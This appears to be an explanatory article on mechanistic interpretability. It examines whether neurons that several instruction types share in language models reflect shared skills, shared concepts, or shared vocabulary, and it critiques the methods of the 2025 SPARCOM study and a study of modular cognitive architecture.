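# General-Purpose Neurons in Language Models: Shared Instruction Processing or Shared Vocabulary?

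## Neurons, instruction types and how their overlap is measured

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and people mostly use it by giving it instructions. An instruction type is a class of requests for the same kind of task, such as classification (for example, sorting reviews as positive or negative), summarization, code or math. The model contains hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons, and researchers can record how active each one is while the model works through a request. They can then list the neurons that look important for each instruction type and compare the lists. In *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that the lists overlap for six instruction types.

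A neuron is called general if a study's selection rule selects it for several instruction types, regardless of what the neuron does. General neurons may do work that many tasks need, or they may only react to words that many instructions contain. The apparent strength of the evidence for either view depends a good deal on how a study defines activity, importance and overlap.

### From tokens to neurons

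A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer of the model adds something to that vector. The running total is the residual stream, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is a token's vector after layer i, a(i) is the output of the layer's attention block, and m(i) is the output of its feed-forward block (MLP). Attention carries information from one token to another. The feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately, and its hidden units are the neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

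Most current models use a gated feed-forward layer. *SwiGLU*, a version that *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed, remains the most widely adopted, according to *Prox* (2026), with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among its users. Its formula is

FFN(x) = (Swish(x W_gate) ⊙ x W_up) W_down

where x is the token's vector, the three W's are learned matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Swish(z) equals z times the sigmoid of z. It stays close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. One neuron corresponds to one column of W_gate, the matching column of W_up and the matching row of W_down. For that neuron alone the formula reduces to

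activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

and the neuron adds its activation times w_down to the residual stream. The activation is a single number, and the model computes a new one for every token. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, list 13,824 neurons in each of the 40 layers of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, which makes 552,960 in all.

A gated neuron's activation is a product, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. If the gate is open and the other factor is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose gate is open only when its activation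 is negative. It promotes the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote one of the Gospels. A study that counted only activations above zero as active would miss this neuron on both prompts, while a study that recorded only the gate's value would count it as active but miss the sign and size of what it adds.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block with several parallel ones, called experts. A router, which is a small learned component, scores the experts for each token, and only the few highest-scoring experts run. The model then sums their outputs, weighted by the router's scores. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which Zhang and colleagues studied, 4 of 60 experts run for each token. Some models also have a shared expert that runs on every token. A neuron has no activation on a token when its expert does not run,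 so how often it fires depends partly on the router.

### Three ways of choosing neurons

To list the "important" neurons for a prompt, researchers score every neuron and keep the top few percent. The score can be the share of the prompt's tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero (frequency), the average absolute activation (magnitude), or an estimate of how much the neuron contributes to a particular output (attribution). *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the activation at the last token by the gradient, which is the rate at which the log-probability of the predicted next token changes with the activation. The product is a rough estimate of how much that log-probability would fall if the activation dropped to zero. Integrated gradients, one of the more elaborate scores, averages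 the gradient along a path from a baseline activation to the actual one.

The table shows how far the three measures can diverge for one invented neuron, using three prompts of 20 tokens each. Suppose the cutoffs for the top 10% are firing on at least 80% of tokens, an average size of at least 0.5, and an attribution score of at least 0.02.

| Prompt | Activations | Gradient at last token | Frequency | Magnitude | Attribution |
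|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 on 19 tokens, including the last; −0.1 on one | 0.5 | 95%, in | 0.1, out | 0.05, in |
| B | the same as in A | 0.01 | 95%, in | 0.1, out | 0.001, out |
| C | 8 on two early tokens; −0.01 on the rest | 0.5 | 10%, out | 0.81, in | 0.005, out |

The neuron's activity is the same in prompts A and B, but the next word depends on it in only one of them. Scoring only the last token ignores the two strong early activations in prompt C, which may well matter because attention can carry their effect forward. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method.

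Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Counting how often neurons activate gives weak and strong activations equal weight, so in a model like this the count mostly reflects activations that barely affect its predictions. The percentage differs between models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and found that the smallest Gemma 3 model must keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest 21.5%.

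Ranking the parts of a model by average activation can miss parts that the model needs. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) used several scores to rank individual rows of the attention and feed-forward weight matrices in LLaMA-3.1-8B. They deleted the 30% that each score ranked lowest and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Perplexity was 97.8 after deletion by integrated gradients but 139,874 after deletion by average activation, so the rows with low activation included many that the model needed. Rows with high activation mattered too, since deleting the top 30% raised perplexity to about 930,000. The activation ranking was almost perfectly reproducible, with a rank correlation of 0.994 between a run on 8 text samples and a run on 128, which shows that a reproducible ranking can still be a poor guide to importance. Because the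 study ranked matrix rows, its result applies to neurons only by analogy.

### Overlap and its chance level

Suppose two instructions each yield a list of 1,000 neurons, and 500 neurons are on both. The overlap as a share of each list is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. Jaccard overlap divides the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one, which gives 500 out of 1,500, or 33%. For lists of equal size, a share s corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of s/(2−s). Readers comparing studies need to know which measure each one reports.

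Neither figure means much without a chance level. Let a model have N neurons, and let each list be an independent random fraction r of them. Each list then holds rN neurons. A neuron lands on both lists with probability r × r, so the expected intersection is r²N, and as a share of one list that is r. The union is both lists together minus what they have in common, 2rN − r²N. Dividing the intersection by the union gives

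expected Jaccard ≈ r²N / (2rN − r²N) = r / (2 − r)

The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages, but the difference is negligible with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Selecting 10% of neurons gives a chance Jaccard of 0.1/1.9, about 5%. Selecting 40% gives 0.4/1.6, or 25%, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding.

The overlap expected by chance is different when lists for more than two instruction types are compared. In LLaMA-2-13B, six random lists would share about half a neuron on average if each contained 10% of the model's neurons, and more than 2,200 if each contained 40%.

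Random lists are a weak standard, though, because any selection rule picks some neurons much more often than others. Shilov and colleagues kept the five neurons with the highest attribution in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B for each of ten million prompts, most of them ordinary web and encyclopedia text. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, so if the five were chosen at random, a given neuron would be kept for 0.035% of prompts. Seventeen "always on" neurons were kept for more than 20%. For the same reason, the team measured how far the number of times two neurons appeared together exceeded what their individual frequencies would predict, rather than using the raw count.

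The same correction matters for instruction types. If half of each 10% list were neurons that are active on any text and the other half were picked at random, the expected Jaccard overlap would be about 36%, seven times the naive chance level, without any contribution from instructions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that many standard methods yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, so findings should be tested against explicit alternative hypotheses. For general neurons, the natural comparison is the overlap with lists drawn from text that contains no instructions.

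### Switching neurons off and copying activations

Recordings show which neurons are active during a task. To learn what a neuron contributes, researchers change its activation and see how the output changes. Ablation replaces the activation with an uninformative value. Zero ablation sets it to zero, which removes everything the neuron adds. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a chosen set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input from such a set.

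Replacing a neuron's activation with zero is simple but somewhat arbitrary. Zero is typically outside the network's normal operating range, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) cautions, so some of the damage may come from the unusual value itself. Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to its usual range, but they remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve whatever is constant, such as generic grammar processing. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage for isolating a narrow task, but it is a serious drawback for studying general neurons. If a general neuron has an activation of 2 on every instruction, its mean over instructions is also 2, so mean ablation changes nothing, however much the model relies on the neuron. Zero ablation, or a mean taken over text without instructions, could reveal that reliance.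 According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), researchers often leave the choice of reference inputs implicit, along with the replacement value and the measure of damage.

Activation patching copies activations from the model's run on one input into its run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying some activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, those activations carry information about the landmark. This patch does not detect components that respond only to the sentence being in English or stating a location, because both prompts share those features. Similarly, patching from a summarization request into a classification request cannot reveal what the two requests have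 in common, but patching between an instruction and ordinary prose might.

Copying activations from a run that shows a behavior into one that lacks it tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behavior. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activations being replaced are necessary, which doesn't follow from their being sufficient, or the reverse. If they are necessary, replacing them breaks the behavior.

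A neuron can also matter without being necessary on its own. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that together make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. With almost all the other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers switched off, removing all six shifted the model's predictions by 4.56 on a scale where 0 means no change (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Removing any single one left the shift between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six in place. But in a group that copies names from earlier text, removing one particular neuron raised the shift from 0.05 to 7.37. If removing a single neuron does no damage, that is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has no role. It is more informative to remove whole groups and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random neurons.

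### Why one neuron may respond to unrelated things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A famous example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) develops the classic explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that if a layer of n neurons must respond to far more than n features, its neurons must respond to more than one feature on average.

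Researchers disagree about how often neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa attribute some of these responses to spelling, since a neuron that fires for both a lender and a riverside may be responding to the word "bank". In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most apparently unrelated responses developed from one original function, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" comes to cover "diy" and then "do it yourself". Counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, the essay roughly estimates that 90% of these sides in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Tigges and colleagues, who share much of this outlook, still describe some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic". Shone and Dunlap accept that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% or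 fewer of the cases they sampled.

Even modest polysemanticity makes general neurons harder to interpret. A neuron could appear on the code list because it responds to brackets and on the summarization list because it responds to the word "article". It would count as general even though the two tasks share nothing except that neuron.

### Four explanations

The shared-skill explanation is that general neurons perform a computation that several instruction types need, such as working out what form the answer should take. The shared-concept explanation is that they represent a meaning that several instructions contain, however it is worded. The vocabulary explanation is that they respond to word forms that occur in several instruction types. The any-text explanation is that they support language processing in general and would be active without any instruction. All four can be true of different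 neurons in the same model, so evidence for one explanation in a handful of neurons doesn't show how many other neurons it applies to.

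## The 2025 study that found general neurons and named several explanations

Versions of all four explanations appear in one paragraph of the May 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues. Other researchers had traced particular facts, languages and subject areas to small groups of neurons, and the team wanted to know whether following instructions also depends on a small share of a model's parts. They built a dataset of instructions called HexaInst and a method called SPARCOM (short for "sparse component") for comparing the neurons that different instructions activate.

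### The instructions in HexaInst

HexaInst has 1,200 instructions, 200 for each of six types: classification, code, general question answering, generation (open-ended writing), math and summarization. The AI model DeepSeek R1 wrote half of the instructions of each type. The other half comes from public datasets: HumanEval for code, TriviaQA for question answering, Alpaca for generation, MATH-500 for math, and the FLAN Collection for classification and summarization. Two graduate students checked the instructions for errors, redundancy and wrong labels, and a PhD student settled their disagreements.

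Some of the types are narrower than their names. The prompt for the AI-written classification instructions covered only sentiment classification, and the published example from FLAN is also a sentiment task, sorting tweets into positive and negative.

To avoid extraneous information, the team extracted only the instructions and often left out the material those instructions refer to. One example is an instruction to evaluate the emotional response in "this online marketplace comment", but no comment follows. The model can read such an instruction but can't carry it out. Some instructions are complete, such as a math instruction to find the median of five listed numbers.

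### How SPARCOM selects and compares neurons

SPARCOM runs the model on one instruction at a time and scores each neuron by frequency, the share of tokens on which its value is above zero. This value appears to be the gate's output alone, not the full activation. SPARCOM then pools the neurons of all layers and keeps those whose frequency reaches a cutoff, ε. To compare two instruction types, it pairs every instruction of one type with every instruction of the other, computes the Jaccard overlap of each pair's lists of kept neurons, and averages the results.

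Frequency is a coarse measure for short instructions. "Who was the first female presenter of Blue Peter?" has about ten tokens, so a neuron's frequency can take only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth. The smaller LLaMA-2 model has about 352,000 neurons, so many of them must tie, and the method has to keep or drop each tied group as a whole.

The frequency count comes from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, who were looking for neurons that serve one human language. They measured how often each neuron was active in Wikipedia text in each of up to seven languages, scaled those frequencies to add up to 1, and computed their entropy:

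H = −Σ p(k) log p(k)

where p(k) is the scaled frequency for language k. Entropy is high when a neuron responds equally to all languages and low when it favors one or two. Take a neuron that is active on 90% of tokens in all seven languages. Its entropy is log 7, about 1.95, which is the maximum, so the method rejects it. A neuron that is active on 60% of tokens in French and 2% in each of the others has an entropy of about 0.75, and the method is likely to keep it.

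SPARCOM has no such comparison between types, so it would favor the first neuron over the second. Tang and colleagues also tried selecting neurons by frequency alone, taking those active on more than 95% of a language's tokens. Switching those neurons off produced no clear language-specific pattern of damage. Their cutoff and amount of text differed from SPARCOM's, but the result suggests that lists based on frequency alone contain many neurons that are active on almost anything. Such neurons would raise the overlap between every pair of instruction types.

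### What overlapped

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to four instruction-tuned models: LLaMA-2-Chat (7B and 13B), Mistral-7B-Instruct and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat. In all four, instructions of the same type overlapped more than instructions of different types, most clearly for classification, summarization, code and math. Different types also overlapped, and classification and summarization did so to a high degree. Zhang and colleagues show the overlaps in heat maps but give no values from them in the discussion.

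The selected neurons were also spread across the layers in much the same way for all six types. In the models without experts, there were many in the early layers, few in the middle and many at the end. In the Qwen model, the number rose through the early layers, fell, then rose sharply at the end. The team inferred that models probably process all instructions with a shared mechanism.

That inference is weak, because a similar profile appears without any instructions. Using Wikipedia text and a different selection rule, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 language-specific neurons in the second layer of LLaMA-2-70B, about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. The profile may well reflect how these models handle text in general, with early layers converting words into an internal form and late layers converting that form back into words.

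The study does give numbers for a comparison of each model with its base version, which had not yet received instruction training. For the same instruction, the two lists had the following average Jaccard overlap:

| Model family | Lowest type | Highest type |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.44 | 0.59 |

Zhang and colleagues describe these changes as significant and as further support for their method. But for lists of equal size, overlaps of 0.38 and 0.62 mean that the two lists share about 55% and 77% of their neurons. More than half of the neurons that the method selects in a trained model were therefore already selected before instruction training. They may help with following instructions, since base models can follow some instructions too, but instruction training did not create them.

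### Several explanations in one paragraph

According to the 2025 study, the neurons that different instruction types share process "general instruction language" and encode "common functions or conceptual elements" that instructions need. Alternatively, these neurons may handle parts of the processing that have nothing to do with an instruction's content. The study adds that "overlap in certain vocabulary is inevitable" and that this also makes neurons overlap. It suggests that classification and summarization share neurons probably because they require some of the same skills.

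Common functions and shared skills correspond to the shared-skill explanation, conceptual elements to the shared-concept explanation, and inevitable vocabulary overlap to the vocabulary explanation. Content-free processing is close to the any-text explanation, although it could also mean processing that every instruction needs and ordinary prose does not. The study does not choose among these explanations, and its results do not show which is correct.

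They are more definite about the overlap within a type. They argue that because instructions of one type vary considerably in wording, the high overlap shows that the neurons respond to the core of an instruction and only slightly to its phrasing. But the study doesn't measure how much the wording varies. Two requests for code are likely to share words such as "list", "function" or "return", and two requests for sentiment classification "positive" and "negative". If common words can explain some of the overlap between types, they can explain at least as much within a type, where instructions have more words in common.

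Later work on Tang's method gives a reason to take this seriously. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, rewrote sentences from languages such as Hindi in Latin letters and selected language neurons again. The new lists typically had a Jaccard overlap below 0.3 with the lists for the original script. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the lists much less. Neurons that seemed to represent a language were therefore largely responding to its written form. SPARCOM selects neurons by a different rule, using English instructions, so the finding doesn't transfer directly. But it shows how neurons with a label such as "Hindi" or "classification" can be responding to surface form.

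### The missing cutoff

The study gives no value for ε, so readers can't work out the chance level of overlap. Its text describes ε as a top percentile, but its formula uses it as the frequency that a neuron must reach. An average overlap of 0.3 between two instruction types, for example, would be 60 times the chance level of 0.005 if each type's list held 1% of all neurons, but barely above the chance level of 0.25 if each list held 40%.

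Other studies report the figures needed for this calculation. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares sets of neurons that help detect text from different AI models. The average Jaccard overlap is low, at 0.073, but it is roughly 24 times the value of about 0.003 expected for random sets of the same sizes. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies Tang's method to programming languages. It reports activation cutoffs of 0.531 and 0.554 for two models and warns that the method depends heavily on such settings.

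The code could settle the matter, but Zhang and colleagues promised to release it and the dataset only after the paper was accepted. In June 2026, the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, still had no link to a dataset or model.

### Pairs, sources and the diagonal

To save computing time, the team based the heat maps on 300 randomly chosen instructions and 2,500 pairs per cell, which implies 50 instructions per type. For two different types, 50 × 50 gives 2,500 ordinary pairs. For a type compared with itself, the same count includes 50 pairs in which an instruction meets itself, with an overlap of exactly 1. If the other 2,450 pairs have an average overlap of J, the cell on the diagonal shows

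(50 × 1 + 2,450 × J) / 2,500 = 0.02 + 0.98J

With the self-pairs included, a true average of 0.30 would appear as 0.314, and they can never add more than 0.02. This minor flaw can't explain a clearly darker diagonal unless the color scale covers a very small range.

The 2,500 pairs are also not independent observations, because each instruction appears in many of them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with both problems in a related comparison of tasks. It leaves out each task's overlap with itself, then shuffles the tasks' domain labels 10,000 times to see how large a gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap arises by chance. A similar shuffle of instruction labels would have suited HexaInst.

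A more serious problem is that most types have their own source. HumanEval supplied only code and TriviaQA only questions, so higher overlap within a type may partly reflect a dataset's style. Classification and summarization are the exception because both draw on FLAN, and they are also the pair singled out for high overlap. The FLAN examples also have similar phrasing. One begins "In this task, you are given a text from tweets", and the other begins "Given the background description of some cooking related query".

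If half of the sampled instructions of each type came from FLAN, a quarter of the pairs between the two types would join two FLAN instructions. If their shared style raised the overlap of those pairs by 0.2, the cell would rise by 0.05. Half of the dataset consists of AI-written instructions, included to separate the effects of source and type. Comparing only those instructions would remove FLAN's influence, but the reported results pool the two halves.

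### Reading an instruction and carrying it out

SPARCOM counts activations only on the tokens of the instruction. A neuron that helps the model choose which points belong in a summary may become active only once the model starts writing the answer. In that case, SPARCOM would not list it, however important it is to the task.

Even the tokens of the instruction often carry little information about the type. These models process text from left to right, so a neuron's activation on a word can't depend on later words. In the FLAN instruction about tweets, 14 of the 30 words come before "classify". The model processes those 14 words before the task is clear, but they count as much toward the frequency as the rest. Averaging over all tokens therefore favors neurons that handle the common parts of a request.

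The study also contains no ablation. According to its abstract, the experiments demonstrate the "critical role" of these neurons and experts in carrying out instructions, but the experiments only record activity. In the original language-neuron study, Tang and colleagues switched off the Chinese-specific neurons in LLaMA-2-70B. GPT-4's average rating of the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, and its rating of the French answers fell from 4.19 to 3.56. Switching off random neurons lowered the Chinese rating only to 4.18. A similar test of the general neurons would show whether switching them off impairs performance on several instruction types at once, and on ordinary text as well.

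### Do the experts specialize?

Zhang and colleagues recorded how often each expert ran in each layer of the Qwen model and correlated these frequencies between instructions. The correlation was much higher between instructions of the same type than between those of different types, especially for classification, code and math. They take this as evidence that experts specialize in distinct skills. They attribute the weaker correlation that remains between types to general experts, which may process instructions in general or respond to tokens that the instructions share.

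An appendix lists the five most active experts for each type and describes the variation between types as minimal. In the chat model, expert 52 is on all six lists and expert 51 is on five. The lists contain only 12 different experts, whereas six random lists would contain about 24. Two types share 2.5 of their top five experts on average, compared with 0.4 by chance. But the variation isn't quite minimal, because code and math share four experts while classification shares only one with each of them.

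These lists are poor evidence for or against specialization because the appendix almost certainly adds together the counts for different experts that share a number. *Beyond Task-Agnostic* (2026) reports that the model has 24 mixture-of-experts layers with 60 routed experts each, and expert 52 in one layer is a different network from expert 52 in the next. For question answering, the appendix records about 6,600 activations of expert 52 over 200 questions, or 33 per question. An expert can run only once per token in a given layer, and most trivia questions are shorter than 33 tokens, so a single layer probably could not produce that many activations.

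The correlations are better evidence because they keep the layers separate, which avoids this problem. They show that routing differs by type, but not whether it depends on the task or the words. *MoE Lens* (2026) also plots the routing of Qwen's model layer by layer for different kinds of text, and marks the 6.67% of tokens that each expert would receive if the router used all 60 equally. Without such a reference, an expert that receives many tokens from every kind of text can be mistaken for one that specializes in instructions.

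Instruction training seemed to affect experts less than neurons. Expert frequencies before and after training had correlations of 0.91 to 0.94, while the Jaccard overlaps for neurons in the same model were 0.44 to 0.59. The authors suggest that changes in the neurons may therefore account for more of the improvement in performance. But the two measures are not comparable, because a modest shift in scores moves many neurons across the cutoff for selection. If two sets of normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.92, the top 10% of each share about 72% of their members, a Jaccard overlap of only 0.56.

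The search for general experts also misses the most obvious candidates, the four shared experts that the Qwen team included in the model alongside the 60 routed ones. Shared experts run on every token of every instruction type, but they don't appear in a count of the router's choices.

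## The view that general neurons carry shared skills or concepts

Two instruction types may share neurons because the model has to do some of the same work for both. Zhang and colleagues suggest this for classification and summarization, which is plausible because a model almost always has to work out what a reviewer thought in order to classify or summarize the review. The view comes in two forms, which predict different patterns of overlap.

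If general neurons carry shared skills or concepts, the overlap between the neurons used for two tasks should depend on what the tasks require. A model should use many of the same neurons for "7 + 5 =" and "seven plus five equals", even though the two prompts have no words or symbols in common. Two questions about the same football match should share few neurons if one asks for a total and the other asks how the goalkeeper felt.

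If general neurons carry shared concepts, overlap should depend on meaning. A neuron for the idea of summarizing should respond to "summarize this", "give me the gist" and the same request in Spanish. It might also respond to a sentence that mentions summaries without asking for one, whereas a neuron that does part of the summarizing should matter only when there is something to summarize.

### Large components and single neurons

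Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gave an early example of shared skills in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They compared the circuits (the sets of components that produce a behavior) that GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks, completing a sentence with the right person's name and naming the color of an object in a list. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads.

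Attention heads are large units, though, so circuits built from them overlap easily. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. When circuits were built from attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, those of different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56 under one attribution method. Ablating another task's circuit reduced a task's accuracy almost as much as ablating its own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points.

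Circuits made of single neurons, by contrast, overlapped only between closely related tasks, such as the easy and hard versions of the same science exam. Performance on a task also fell far more when its own neurons were removed than when another task's were. A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can both need the block but use different neurons inside it. Overlap between single neurons is therefore better evidence of a shared skill than overlap between blocks.

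### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The main neuron-level evidence for shared skills comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Pengrui Han, Jacob Andreas, Evelina Fedorenko and Andrea Gregor de Varda of MIT. In the human brain, language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning rely on largely separate networks. The team asked whether language models also use largely separate sets of neurons for these abilities.

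They used 46 tasks, each a set of minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two versions of a problem that differ in one relevant detail and have different answers.

| Domain | Tasks | Original version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The keys on the table" (are) | "The key on the table" (is) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 = (3) | 130 − 129 = (1) |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck in the bath (floats) | An iron chain in a pool (sinks) |
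| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali has won a competition (joyful) | Ali has lost it (sad) |

Formal reasoning covers arithmetic, logic, and code with simple algorithms. The six models are instruction-tuned, have 24 to 123 billion parameters, and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The team kept only pairs for which a model got both versions right, and only tasks on which it did so at least 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

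For every neuron, they then calculated

attribution = (activation on original − activation on changed version) × gradient

Shilov and colleagues use a similar product, but their baseline is the neuron's activation on the changed version instead of zero, and they take the gradient of the model's preference for the original answer over the other one. This score approximates activation patching with less compute. They used activations at the last token before the answer and summed each neuron's scores over all pairs in a task. For each task, they listed the top 0.1% of neurons, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

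Two tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. This means they shared about 23% of the neurons in each list when the domain was the same and about 6% when it was different. The gap appeared in all six models and all four domains. Arithmetic problems in digits and in words drew on the same neurons, and math shared many more neurons with code than with physical reasoning. Code and math are separate instruction types in HexaInst, so their overlap is a direct reason to expect that some general neurons perform a shared skill.

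The team also grouped the tasks by neuron overlap, without using the domain labels. The resulting four groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The contrast between domains is much stronger when fewer neurons are selected. With the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap was 5.4 times as high within domains as across them. With the top 5%, it was 14.1% within and 10.2% across, a ratio of only 1.4. The specialized neurons are concentrated at the top of the ranking, so a study with a generous cutoff would mostly select neurons that many tasks share. SPARCOM may be such a study, but its cutoff is unpublished.

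Even the 3.0% across domains is about 60 times the chance level of 0.05%. Some neurons therefore contribute to tasks as different as subtraction and judging emotions. They are the closest equivalent to the general neurons that Zhang and colleagues found. The MIT team did not investigate what these neurons do, but they may help the model choose between two options, which many of the 46 tasks require.

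### What minimal pairs filter out

The subtraction in the formula removes many of the neurons that make overlap hard to interpret. Here is how four invented neurons would score on the pair "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =".

| The neuron responds to | Original | Changed | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any text | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| the plus sign | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| the last digit, without affecting the answer | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
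| the last digit, and affects the answer | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A neuron gets no attribution if it is equally active on all text or if it detects a word or symbol that appears in both versions. SPARCOM would count either kind of neuron if it fired often enough.

The subtraction also removes some neurons that the shared-skill explanation is about. A neuron that detects an addition problem is equally active on both versions, so it scores zero however much the model relies on it. The same would happen to a neuron that detects a request for a summary or keeps the answer in the requested form. For most of the 46 tasks, the method finds neurons that process the details of a problem and misses those that detect what kind of problem it is. There are a few exceptions, including a task where the model sorts numbers in ascending order in one version and descending order in the other.

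Some word detectors can also score highly. A neuron that responds to "won" but not to "lost", and makes "joyful" more likely, would do so even if it only links two words that often occur together.

### Switching off another task's neurons

Attribution is an estimate, so the team tested it by ablation. They gave a model the original version of one problem, such as a logic problem, and chose the neurons listed for a different task, such as addition. They then replaced those neurons' activations with their values on the changed version of the logic problem. If both tasks depend on these neurons, the model should move toward the wrong answer.

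Across 2,070 task pairs, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The table shows each domain's overlap and how much accuracy fell after its neurons were ablated.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
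| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two losses is not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

Much of these losses comes from the replacement values, which steer the model toward the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the team also tried setting the neurons to zero, which only removes their contribution. The loss was then 6.2 points instead of 32.9 within formal reasoning, and 1.5 instead of 5.6 within social reasoning. Losses in other domains were 0.6 to 0.7 points, so the neurons still mattered mostly to their own domain.

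Adding up scores over many problems can also hide how much the important neurons vary from one problem to the next. Li and Subramani listed the top 10% of neurons for each example. The neurons that appeared on at least half of a task's lists typically made up only about 4% of any one list. On most tasks, removing these recurring neurons did more damage than removing the same number of random neurons. A shared skill may therefore rely on a few recurring neurons along with many that vary by problem.

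The neurons identified also depend on the attribution method. When Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same task, the resulting neuron lists had an average overlap of only 0.16. The MIT team found nearly as much overlap, 0.129, between different tasks in one domain, although the two studies used different cutoffs.

### Could shared vocabulary explain the domains?

Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings. Tasks might therefore share neurons because they use the same words or words with related meanings. Besides using minimal pairs, the MIT team made two checks.

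They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that handles grammar but not reasoning. It got both versions of a language problem right 77% of the time, but only 3% to 9% in the other domains, because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. GPT-2 does represent the meanings of physical and social words, so if related words were enough to produce the four groups, those groups should appear in GPT-2 too. Overlap in GPT-2 was 2.67 times as high within domains as across them, but this came mostly from the language tasks. Without those tasks, the ratio was 1.57.

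The comparison is suggestive but not decisive. Attribution has little to measure when a model treats both versions alike, and 0.1% of the neurons in GPT-2 small is only about 37. GPT-2 small's neuron lists for the reasoning tasks may therefore be mostly noise, whether or not vocabulary matters in larger models.

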